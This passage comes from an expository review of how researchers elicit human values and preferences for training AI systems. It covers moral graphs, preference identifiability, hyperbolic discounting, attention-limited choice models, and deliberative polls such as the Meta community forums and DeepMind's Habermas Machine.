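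The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a son who won't do his homework, or someone asks which weapons the rioters of January 6 used. A GPT-4 interviewer then asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked what good thing the rule protected, when the participant had lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to.

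The interviewer summarised the participant's answers on a "values card", which had a title and a list of things to attend to, and the participant could edit the card. The cards can distinguish people who use the same word differently. For example, one card about honesty might list doubts about the evidence, while another might list phrases that the listener could misunderstand.

Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, for the kind of situation in the story. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best values for a situation, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm first developed to rank web pages. An arrow from a highly ranked value raises a value's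 rank more than an arrow from a low-ranked one. If people consider B wiser than A and C wiser than B, C benefits from both judgements.

Participants liked the process, which took about 15 minutes. About 97% ended up with a card, 89% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph, even if others voted that a different value was wiser. People who started with political slogans felt as well represented as everyone else. But people can be satisfied with a process that misrepresents the public, and other parts of the evidence are weaker.

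Klingefjord and colleagues hoped the method would bring out relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. They found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value that came up in about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%).

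They also found that participants were as likely to select values from another question (38.3%) as values from their own (38.2%). They took this as a sign that the values apply to new situations. It could equally mean that some cards are so general that they suit almost anything, which would be a problem for a method that aims to give detailed guidance.

The stories are the biggest weakness. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect good storytelling. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. To measure the effect of the storytelling, half the participants could read about someone who moves from restraint to candour, and half about someone who moves from candour to restraint. If both halves think the person became wiser, a developer can't learn from the arrow which value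 is wiser. The researchers also had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they couldn't show whether people would prefer the resulting model's behaviour.

### Turning written reasons into principles

Bell and colleagues started from explanations that annotators had already written in the HelpSteer2 dataset. A language model rewrote each explanation as one or more general principles, and the researchers grouped similar principles. The model then summarised each group, and the researchers kept the principles that best predicted the annotators' choices.

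People give these reasons to explain their choices between the answers they see, so they rarely mention faults that the model no longer has. If a model never insults anyone, for example, annotators have no occasion to object to insults. Bell and colleagues therefore added principles from the PRISM study, whose participants had said how AI should behave before they talked to any model. Fairness came up in 11.5% of the PRISM statements and 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, while safety came up in 10.7% of the PRISM statements and 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 reasons.

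The final list had ten principles, five from each source. The researchers compared it with ten principles that an older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, had inferred from choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. The old list was mostly about style, such as using clear paragraphs, while the new one also included principles about avoiding harmful information and bias.

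The preference for the new list doesn't show that asking for reasons helped, because the new list also differed from the old one in using people's general statements about AI, which came from PRISM. Many of those who preferred the new list mentioned ethics, safety or fairness, which are much more common in the general statements than in the reasons. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need a third list that used only the reasons. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they rated the two lists almost the same, but rated the old principles as fairer.

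Bell and colleagues also trained a small language model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. They judged that 11% of the answers from the model trained on the new list contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% for the other model. The content of the list clearly affected the model, but we still don't know where the useful content came from. Bell and colleagues describe their principles as candidates that the people affected should still discuss and approve.

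### What people write when nobody supplies the options

In PRISM's general statements, participants told an AI model in two to five sentences how to behave in every task. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these statements by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of statements, followed by friendliness and care (23%), usefulness (22%), politeness (22%) and protection from harm (21%).

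Even the 49% wanted different things. Some asked for facts that experts agree on, some for every side of a question so they could decide for themselves, and some for truths that are unpopular or politically incorrect. A model that always followed the experts would satisfy the first group but annoy the third. On other subjects, people openly disagreed. Among the 15% who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 57% wanted it to be more like a person and 33% wanted it to be less like one. Many answers also included conditions, such as "unless explicitly requested by the user", which people can't express by choosing between two responses.

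The percentages show what came to mind, and people may care about things they didn't mention, so it would be wrong to conclude that 78% of people don't mind a rude assistant. Answers averaged only 40 words, in a survey of about 20 questions that took a median of 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale go too far when they suggest that models still make things up because current training fails to identify what people want. Developers know that users want accurate answers, and the harder problem is producing them.

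The results also depend on how researchers sort the answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale first let a language model create categories as it read, but these became too broad or repetitive as the number of answers grew. They then adapted an existing list of values, and one researcher sorted the answers into those values. A second person checked a tenth of them. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people scored 0.49, and a person and a language model scored 0.55 on the same sample. The model therefore agreed with a human coder about as well as another human did, although the first coder had seen the model's results before finishing. With agreement this modest, values at 21%, 22% and 23% can't be meaningfully ranked.

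### Whose categories they are

The same problem arises on a much larger scale in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 volunteers in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked participants what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards that, and how its development might go against what they valued. It adapted its follow-up questions to each answer. Claude then classified each interview under one main hope and as many concerns as applied.

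The most common hope was to do better work (19%), followed by personal growth or wellbeing (14%) and help with organising life (14%). About 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. The most common concerns were unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). About 12% complained that AI is too restricted and 11% that it is too agreeable. A developer deciding how AI should treat the business plan would have to satisfy both groups.

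Hopes and fears often went together. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic acknowledges that the interview may have encouraged people to pair the two, because questions about hopes came first, followed by questions about what would threaten them. But across five pairs of benefits and harms, people who valued the benefit were between 1.6 and 3 times as likely as others to fear the harm, and Anthropic argues that question order alone would have affected all five about equally. That is plausible, though people may be more easily led on some subjects than others.

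It is debatable how far the categories are the respondents' own. In the study's favour, people answered in their own words and could raise anything they liked. The follow-up questions also revealed reasons that a list of options would have missed. Many people first asked for help with work, then said they wanted more time with their families when the interviewer asked what that help would make possible.

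But the interviewer's question encouraged people to look for a deeper purpose, and Claude then had to choose between their first answer and their second. Somebody who wanted AI to handle email could be classified under "time freedom" instead of "professional excellence". The categories are also broad. "Personal transformation" includes people who want a thinking partner, help with their mental health or a romantic relationship with an AI, and these would call for very different behaviour from a model. The coding rules also affected the results. Claude counted unreliability as a concern for 27% of people when it sorted their answers about concerns, but for 37% when it searched the whole interview.

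A developer could check a summary of someone's reasons by asking that person whether it is accurate, as Klingefjord and colleagues did with their values cards. But people tend to agree with whatever summary they read, so it would be better to show each person two plausible summaries, ask which is closer to what they meant, and let them reject both.

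## Separating what people want from the mistakes in their answers

A respondent who says the assistant should not comment on the business plan may think unrequested criticism is rude, or may have misread the figures and thought the plan was sound. The answer looks the same in the data either way. Every answer depends on what the person wants and on the process that turns those wants into an answer, including misreadings, habits and shortcuts. To correct mistakes, researchers have to separate the two, but they see only the combined result. This raises the question of identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind could single out one explanation.

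### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to separate what a person wants from their mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, p(R). The observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing. The observer must then infer p and R from p(R).

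Suppose a respondent always chooses A, warning the user. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B and C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | A |
| Fixed: takes A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | A |

A developer who believes the first row of the table should train the assistant to warn users. A developer who believes the second should train it never to warn them, and one who believes the third has learned nothing about what the respondent wants. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Asking the respondent directly doesn't help, because the reply is also behaviour, and an anti-rational agent would say the opposite of what it wants.

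When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any such program can be extended to produce the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each pair in the table needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so all three are about as simple as possible. Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic account of a person from one with the signs of both planner and reward reversed, because reversing them takes only a few more lines.

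Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the realistic account is probably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if this conjecture is wrong, the mirror-image result is enough to defeat the appeal to simplicity.

Nobody seriously believes that respondents are anti-rational. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that they share normative assumptions about what counts as wanting something or as making a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. One of them is that people usually try to get what they want, which rules out the second row of the table. Harder cases remain. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and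 colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but a system that assumed the student favored short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing all night.

### What a delayed payment shows

Experiments can rule out some explanations once researchers accept a few such assumptions. Suppose a person values an amount A, paid after D days, at A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. This is hyperbolic discounting, and it fits many people's choices better than a constant daily rate does. With k = 0.2, the person makes these two choices:

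| Choice | Value of 100 | Value of 110 | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now or 110 tomorrow | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 | 100 |
| 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 | 110 |

By day 30, the person will want to switch to the earlier payment of 100. Their preference changes when that payment is five days away, because both payments are then worth 50 to them. If researchers vary the delay and find that the preference changes at D days, they can calculate k = 1/(10 − D) for these two amounts.

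The reversal rules out a constant discount rate, which would make the person choose the same way on both dates. Random error could make that choice less consistent but wouldn't reliably reverse it. Researchers would also need to rule out distrust, since someone who doubts that the experimenter will pay tomorrow has a good reason to take the money now. They could do this by making every payment, including the immediate one, through the same reliable channel.

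Even then, the data don't show which choice expresses the preference. The person may want the 110 but give in to temptation when the 100 is close. Or they may want money today, and choose patiently only because an extra day matters little when it is far off. Or perhaps they want different things at different times, and neither choice is a mistake. All three accounts predict the same answers, so calling either choice an error requires a further normative assumption, for instance that people's plans count for more than their impulses.

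The formula also doesn't specify how the person plans. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership, where joining is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, but once the person has joined, the rest of it is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A resolute person joins and exercises anyway, a naive one joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated one foresees this and never joins. An observer who sees an unused membership therefore can't tell how much the person values fitness without knowing how they plan.

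### Estimating preferences and errors together

Psychology can supply a list of plausible planners. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a statistical model that weights many combinations of preferences, false beliefs, impatience and random error by how likely each is to produce the observed behaviour.

In Evans and colleagues' main example, someone walks to lunch three times, eating at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, the person takes a long route that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model that counts choices infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model treats the detour as an attempt to avoid temptation, and gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 27 (54%) agreed,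 but this sample is too small to distinguish that result from an even split. Another test supports the model better: 120 people who had already seen evidence of a preference for the café rated temptation as the best explanation for similar walks.

The people in these tests judged a fictional character, who had no true preferences to check the model against, so the tests could show only that the model reasons as people do. To avoid this problem, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality* and set their rewards themselves. They gave the simulated people eight kinds of bias or noise, such as optimism and short-sightedness, and tried to recover the rewards from their behaviour in 20 small artificial environments.

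Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased agent as rational apart from random error could give worse results than making no inference and keeping the initial guess. But when they used the correct model of the error, seven of the eight kinds of error made the agent's rewards easier to recover than a perfectly rational agent's, at least at some strengths. In their example, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake if they like speed and stays put if they don't, so their short-sightedness reveals the preference. This result assumes the error is known exactly, but with real people researchers have to estimate it.

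Shah and colleagues tried to learn the error from data instead of choosing it from a list. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks. In simulations, learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong model of planning. However, the neural network they used planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases increased it. They concluded that systems would need both data and known facts about human bias for the foreseeable future.

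Social scientists can often arrange tasks in which they know what people want. For example, they can pay participants for correct answers about business plans, measure their typical mistakes, and use those measurements to correct judgements on questions with no answer key. This works only if people make the same mistakes on both kinds of question. That assumption seems reasonable for misread interest rates but much less so for moral questions, and Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task.

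### Differences that people overlook

People make some errors because they don't look closely. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. Two polished versions of the business plan might look equally good to most respondents, even though one contains a false claim about the loan.

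In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one answer over another is

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in value that a person would see after full consideration, β is the attention the comparison gets, and η is any pull unrelated to that difference, such as a habit of choosing the left-hand answer. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that η is 0 and β is the same for every pair. With η = 0, a difference of 0.2 at full attention (β = 1) and a difference of 2 at a tenth of that attention both give 55% for the better answer. More answers would measure the 55% more precisely but could never separate β from Δ. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, in the format that developers use most.

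Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank answers wrongly when every majority is right. Suppose X is truly better than Y, and Y is better than Z. The flaw in Z is obvious beside Y but easy to miss beside X, so people choose as follows:

| Pair | Share choosing the better answer | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 0.4 |
| X over Z | 60% | 0.4 |
| Y over Z | 88% | 2.0 |

A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, but no three scores fit these results, because the gaps from X to Y and from Y to Z add up to 2.4, while the gap from X to Z is 0.4. The best-fitting scores put Y first because Y beat Z by a wide margin, even though 60% of people preferred X to Y.

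Xing looked for such inconsistencies in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. After Xing removed ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models remained. Inconsistencies that no set of scores could fit made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The excess is small and became weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that it could also have arisen because different people voted on different pairs and prompts. The votes are therefore evidence against a single score per model, but only weak evidence that inattention is the cause.

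Response times may provide some of the missing information. Xing analysed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. So response time gave some indication of how large the difference was, while a single choice gave almost none. But the experiment didn't include differences that people could easily overlook. Someone who misses a false claim about a loan may take as long as someone comparing two equally good answers.

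A more direct test would point out the claim to a random half of respondents. If 85% of those respondents choose the accurate version, compared with 55% of the rest, the even split mostly reflected inattention. Researchers should also point out equally prominent but harmless details in other pairs, to check that people don't mark a version down just because something in it was pointed out.

### Models of how people decide

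*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) models the shortcuts people use in moral choices. In two studies, one with 15 participants and the other with 40, each participant repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The model learns how each person simplifies each fact about a patient, then adds up the results. For instance, some people care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many.

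| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people using known shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cousins and colleagues' best version | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The new model predicts real people only negligibly better than logistic regression, a standard method that gives each fact a fixed weight, but it also produces a description that people can inspect. According to the model, one participant gave the first dependent far more weight than the second, and considered years of life gained only when the patient had no dependents. Researchers could show the participant these rules and ask whether they are convenient shortcuts or considered views.

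The model alone can't settle that question. It also assumes that the order in which the patients appear makes no difference, which is sensible for an ideal decision but false for many real ones. Cousins and colleagues ask whether excluding such deviations from the ideal aligns a system with people's actual decisions or with an idealised version of them.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presents Centaur, a much larger behavioural model made by training a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in nearly all the experiments. This makes it useful for finding behaviour that existing theories fail to explain and trying out an experiment before recruiting anyone.

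Centaur, however, predicts the combined result of preferences and errors without separating them. With a perfect version, researchers would know everything people would do but have no way to tell which of it people want, which is where Armstrong and Mindermann's argument starts. The model could predict that someone will take 100 today in one choice and 110 in 31 days in another, without showing which choice to respect. An assistant trained to imitate its predictions would also imitate the mistakes.

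### Whether there is a true preference to find

All these methods assume that people have preferences beneath their errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reject this assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They object that behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices, without any psychological evidence that the inner agent exists. Suppose a cafeteria customer chooses cake when cake is displayed first and fruit when fruit is displayed first. Even someone who reasoned perfectly might want cake more after seeing it first. If so, the display changed what the customer wanted, and a researcher could not find a "true" preference by correcting faulty reasoning.

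Experiments suggest that people often work out their preferences while answering. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people a bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large one. Many chose the first but put a higher price on the second. Of 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the likelier win. Both questions asked which bet was worth more to them, and the answer depended on the format. (A change of wording can have a similar effect.)

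In "Coherent Arbitrariness", Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would pay an amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number for various goods, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher numbers offered considerably more. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects when they repeated the procedure, so the size of the effect is doubtful. Even in the original experiment, nearly everyone offered more for the better of two similar products. Their rankings were therefore not arbitrary, even if the amounts were, which is a point in favour of asking people for comparisons.

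Sugden's objection is convincing in the cafeteria example and perhaps in the delayed payment example. It is much weaker when a respondent has misread an interest rate of 40% as 4%. Almost anyone would call that a mistake after seeing the correct figure, and a developer can rely on that judgment without assuming that the respondent has an inner rational agent.

People also accept some corrections to their reasoning. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which general rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. When participants later broke a rule they had selected, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change the choice, drop the rule or leave both as they were. Many changed the choice. But acceptance isn't always stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an older study in which people disagreed about the rational answer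 to a problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for one side. Sugden could reply that accepting a correction is just another choice that depends on the circumstances. Researchers would have to test whether people still accept a correction after hearing the opposing argument, which is one reason to let respondents discuss a question before they answer.

A developer may not need to settle every case. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose ranking one option above another only if people never choose the second when both are available, under any conditions that count as valid. This leaves some pairs unranked. The person with k = 0.2 will give up 100 today only for more than 120 tomorrow, but will give up 100 on day 30 for anything over about 103 on day 31. The patient and impatient readings both favor waiting for 130 and not waiting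 for 101, so an assistant can act on them in those cases. They disagree only between about 103 and 120, where the assistant should ask the user.

Partial answers are less useful when a system has to plan on someone's behalf. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly all of the environments they consider, unlimited observation of a hyperbolic discounter cannot rule out reward functions that call for different plans at a constant discount rate. Suppose the same person divides tomorrow's benefits by 1.2 and declines to exercise, and researchers can tell from how consistently they decline that exercising has a present value of −11.7. The effort might have a value of −95 and bring a benefit of 100 tomorrow (−95 + 100/1.2), or have a value of −28.3 and bring a benefit of 20 (−28.3 + 20/1.2). An adviser who gave both days equal weight would recommend exercise in the first case, for a net gain of 5,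 and advise against it in the second, for a net loss of 8.3. Watching the person decline again wouldn't distinguish the two cases, but asking how much they dislike the effort could.

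## Letting people learn and discuss before they answer

People can often correct their own mistakes if they get the facts, hear opposing views and have time to think. A respondent who misread the interest rate on the business loan may notice the error when someone else mentions the rate. Another, who wanted the assistant to say nothing, may change their mind after listening to a person who lost their savings because nobody warned them, or may hear the full case for a warning and still prefer silence. Either way, their answer after the discussion is closer to a considered judgement than their first answer.

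Nelson, in *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), calls an opinion poll a snapshot of an issue that is still changing. He recommends deliberation, which lets people learn about a technology, discuss it with others and work out their priorities. He also claims that the resulting positions change less quickly, but gives no data for this.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it. The organisers follow these steps:

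1. They draw a random sample of the population and survey its views.
2. They give participants a briefing that outside experts have checked for balance.
3. They divide participants at random into small moderated groups, which discuss the proposals and agree on questions to ask.
4. Experts who disagree with one another answer those questions in front of everyone.
5. Participants answer the original survey again.
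6. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating.

The control group shows how much opinions change between the two surveys for other reasons, such as a scandal in the news. If support for option B, asking the user first, rises from 5.0 to 6.0 out of 10 among participants and from 5.0 to 5.4 among controls, the effect of deliberating is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 points.

As in a deliberative poll, the organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lottery, and the members hear evidence and question experts. The members then write recommendations together, often over several weekends. This produces rules in their own words, with reasons and exceptions, rather than percentages for questions that the organisers wrote. For instance, an assembly might recommend that an assistant ask before criticising unless the user could lose their home. But an assembly is usually too small to show how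 many people in the country would agree after the same process, and its members may have accepted some points as part of a bargain.

### What changed in the forums on AI chatbots

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held deliberative polls in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,545 people who deliberated over a weekend and 1,108 controls. For four of the proposals, the table shows the change in the participants' average rating minus the change in the controls', on a scale from 0 to 10. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

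| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Chatbots should use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 0.57* | 0.33 | 0.99* | 0.51* |
| Informed users may use chatbots as they like, including for romance | −0.35 | 0.60* | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| Chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | 0.30 | 1.01* | 0.13 | 0.39 |

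The first two rows are the best evidence that deliberation changed people's views. In all four countries, participants became less willing to let chatbots use their conversations secretly and more willing to allow it with consent and control. Most other opinions changed little. Of 144 comparisons (36 questions in four countries), 30 were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. The US had only four significant results, compared with about two expected by chance. Chang and colleagues argue that an opinion people still hold after hearing all the counterarguments is also a considered judgement. That is reasonable, but with about 400 participants per country, the polls could easily have missed small changes.

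The German results need more caution. Before the event, participants there already differed significantly from the controls on several questions, and five of Germany's eight significant changes narrowed one of these gaps. On national sources, for example, participants started 0.7 points below the controls and then rose a full point relative to them. Some of these changes may be chance differences in the first survey evening out, which would have happened without any discussion.

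The polls also didn't use a random sample. YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. Of the 3,974 people invited to deliberate, 39% did so, while 74% of those assigned to the control group completed its much smaller task. Subtracting the control group's change removes fixed differences between the two groups, but the estimate would still be biased if people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots are also more willing to change their minds.

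Stanford has since held similar events. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) covers nearly 900 participants and 1,033 controls in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on regulation, with 202 participants from across the US and 52 from Colorado. A month later, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, in a forum involving Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Participants were wary of agents in medicine and finance but more open to them if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of assuming them, and both preferences resemble option B.

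### The Habermas Machine

Live discussion requires people to be available at the same time. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried an alternative in which participants never meet and a language model mediates between them (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). They named the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

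Each member of a group, usually of five, first writes a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. A second model, trained on the rankings of earlier participants, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones. The members then rank the selected statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft new statements and selects among them in the same way. The members rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

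Suppose the drafts about the business plan are "always warn", "ask first" and "say nothing". The second model predicts that two members would rank them in that order, two would rank them in the reverse order, and one would put "ask first" at the top, followed by "always warn". "Ask first" beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the system selects it, although only one member likes it best. The voting rule also stops nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

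The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, 439 participants formed 75 groups, and a randomly chosen member of each group served as the human mediator. Mediators could earn a bonus for writing the more popular statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters also found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries. The machine therefore modestly outperformed amateurs at writing a single draft, as the experiment didn't include professional mediators or let the human mediators revise their statements after criticism.

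Revision seems to be valuable. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 245 people, in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received only some of them. Participants ranked the statements higher when the machine had received the critiques.

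Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue. It rose by about eight points on average. When one member of a 3–2 group joins the majority, agreement rises from 20 to 60, so one such switch in every five groups would produce an average rise of eight points. Agreement didn't change among 372 people who rated one another's opinions without a mediator, but it rose in rounds that the human mediators won. This suggests that the mediation mattered more than the AI.

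The DeepMind team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three one-hour sessions. The team called this a virtual citizens' assembly, though it had no expert testimony. Agreement rose again, and groups that had no contact with one another moved in the same direction on some questions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

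Critics mostly object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several objections, including Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that participants cannot talk to one another directly. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe disagreement as well as agreement. A description of disagreement would be more useful for training an AI system. Five people might all endorse "assistants should be honest but tactful", but that statement supports A, B or C, and a system that looks for the statement with the widest support may often find one this vague.

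### Whether the answers are better

Deliberation could make people's answers better informed, more consistent, more widely shared or more correct, and evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others.

Chang and colleagues used five factual questions, all answered in the briefing, to test whether participants were better informed. Scores rose on all five in three countries and on four in Brazil. The share of American participants who knew what a chatbot's "hallucinations" are rose from 34% to 50%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models learn from rose only from 20% to 24%. Many participants therefore still lacked basic facts when they gave their considered judgements.

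Consistency matters more for training a model, and there is less evidence on it. Researchers could ask participants the same questions again months later, or check whether their answers about particular cases follow the principles they endorsed. They could also repeat the split-sample experiments after deliberation, to see whether "forbid" and "not allow" still produce different answers. A harder test would be to run the same deliberation with two separate random samples, presenting the case for candour first to one and the case for restraint first to the other. If the two samples reached different majorities, a developer would have no reason to treat either majority's view as what the public thinks on reflection.

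Researchers have most often measured agreement, partly because it is easy to measure, but it can miss changes of opinion. If two people move from A to C and two others move from C to A, four people have changed their minds but the totals are the same. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that opinion change after deliberation is related to people taking up well-reasoned arguments, and suggests that standard measures of polarisation may miss the resulting patterns. This mildly supports the idea that people respond to reasons as well as to social pressure. Agreement can also rise because less confident members give in.

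Nobody has measured whether learning and discussion make people's answers about values more correct, because there are no known correct answers to compare them with. Researchers can test correctness only on factual questions, as they do when people judge debates between experts or AI systems. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

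### Polarisation, dominance and bias

Discussion can push people's views further apart, especially if everyone in a group already leans the same way. Deliberative polls guard against this by mixing people at random and giving them arguments from both sides. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) analysed four such polls in the US, including America in One Room, which had 523 participants in 2019. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by an average of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale across the questions. But in Brazil, the gap between the shares of men and women who wanted humanlike chatbots grew from 7 to 14 percentage points during the 2023 forum.

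Hewitt and colleagues also had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six language models for about ten minutes. Three quarters discussed proposals from those polls, and the rest discussed travel. Discussing the proposals shifted average opinions in broadly the same directions as the polls had, while talking about travel did not. But the chats didn't reduce the gap between the parties, and the overall spread of opinions grew slightly. Information and arguments may be enough to shift average opinion, but opponents may need to meet for their views to move closer. The difference could also arise because people spend longer in a deliberative poll.

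Confident speakers can dominate a group. On Stanford's video platform, software manages the queue of speakers and prompts people who have been silent. Participants in all four countries rated their small groups above 8 out of 10, but this measures satisfaction, not whether everyone had an equal say. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* provides more direct evidence from Afghanistan, where it reports that software moderators increased women's participation. The Habermas Machine removes the problem of speaking time by collecting opinions in private and giving each predicted ranking equal weight. Minorities made up 29% of members on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, so the revisions slightly favoured them.

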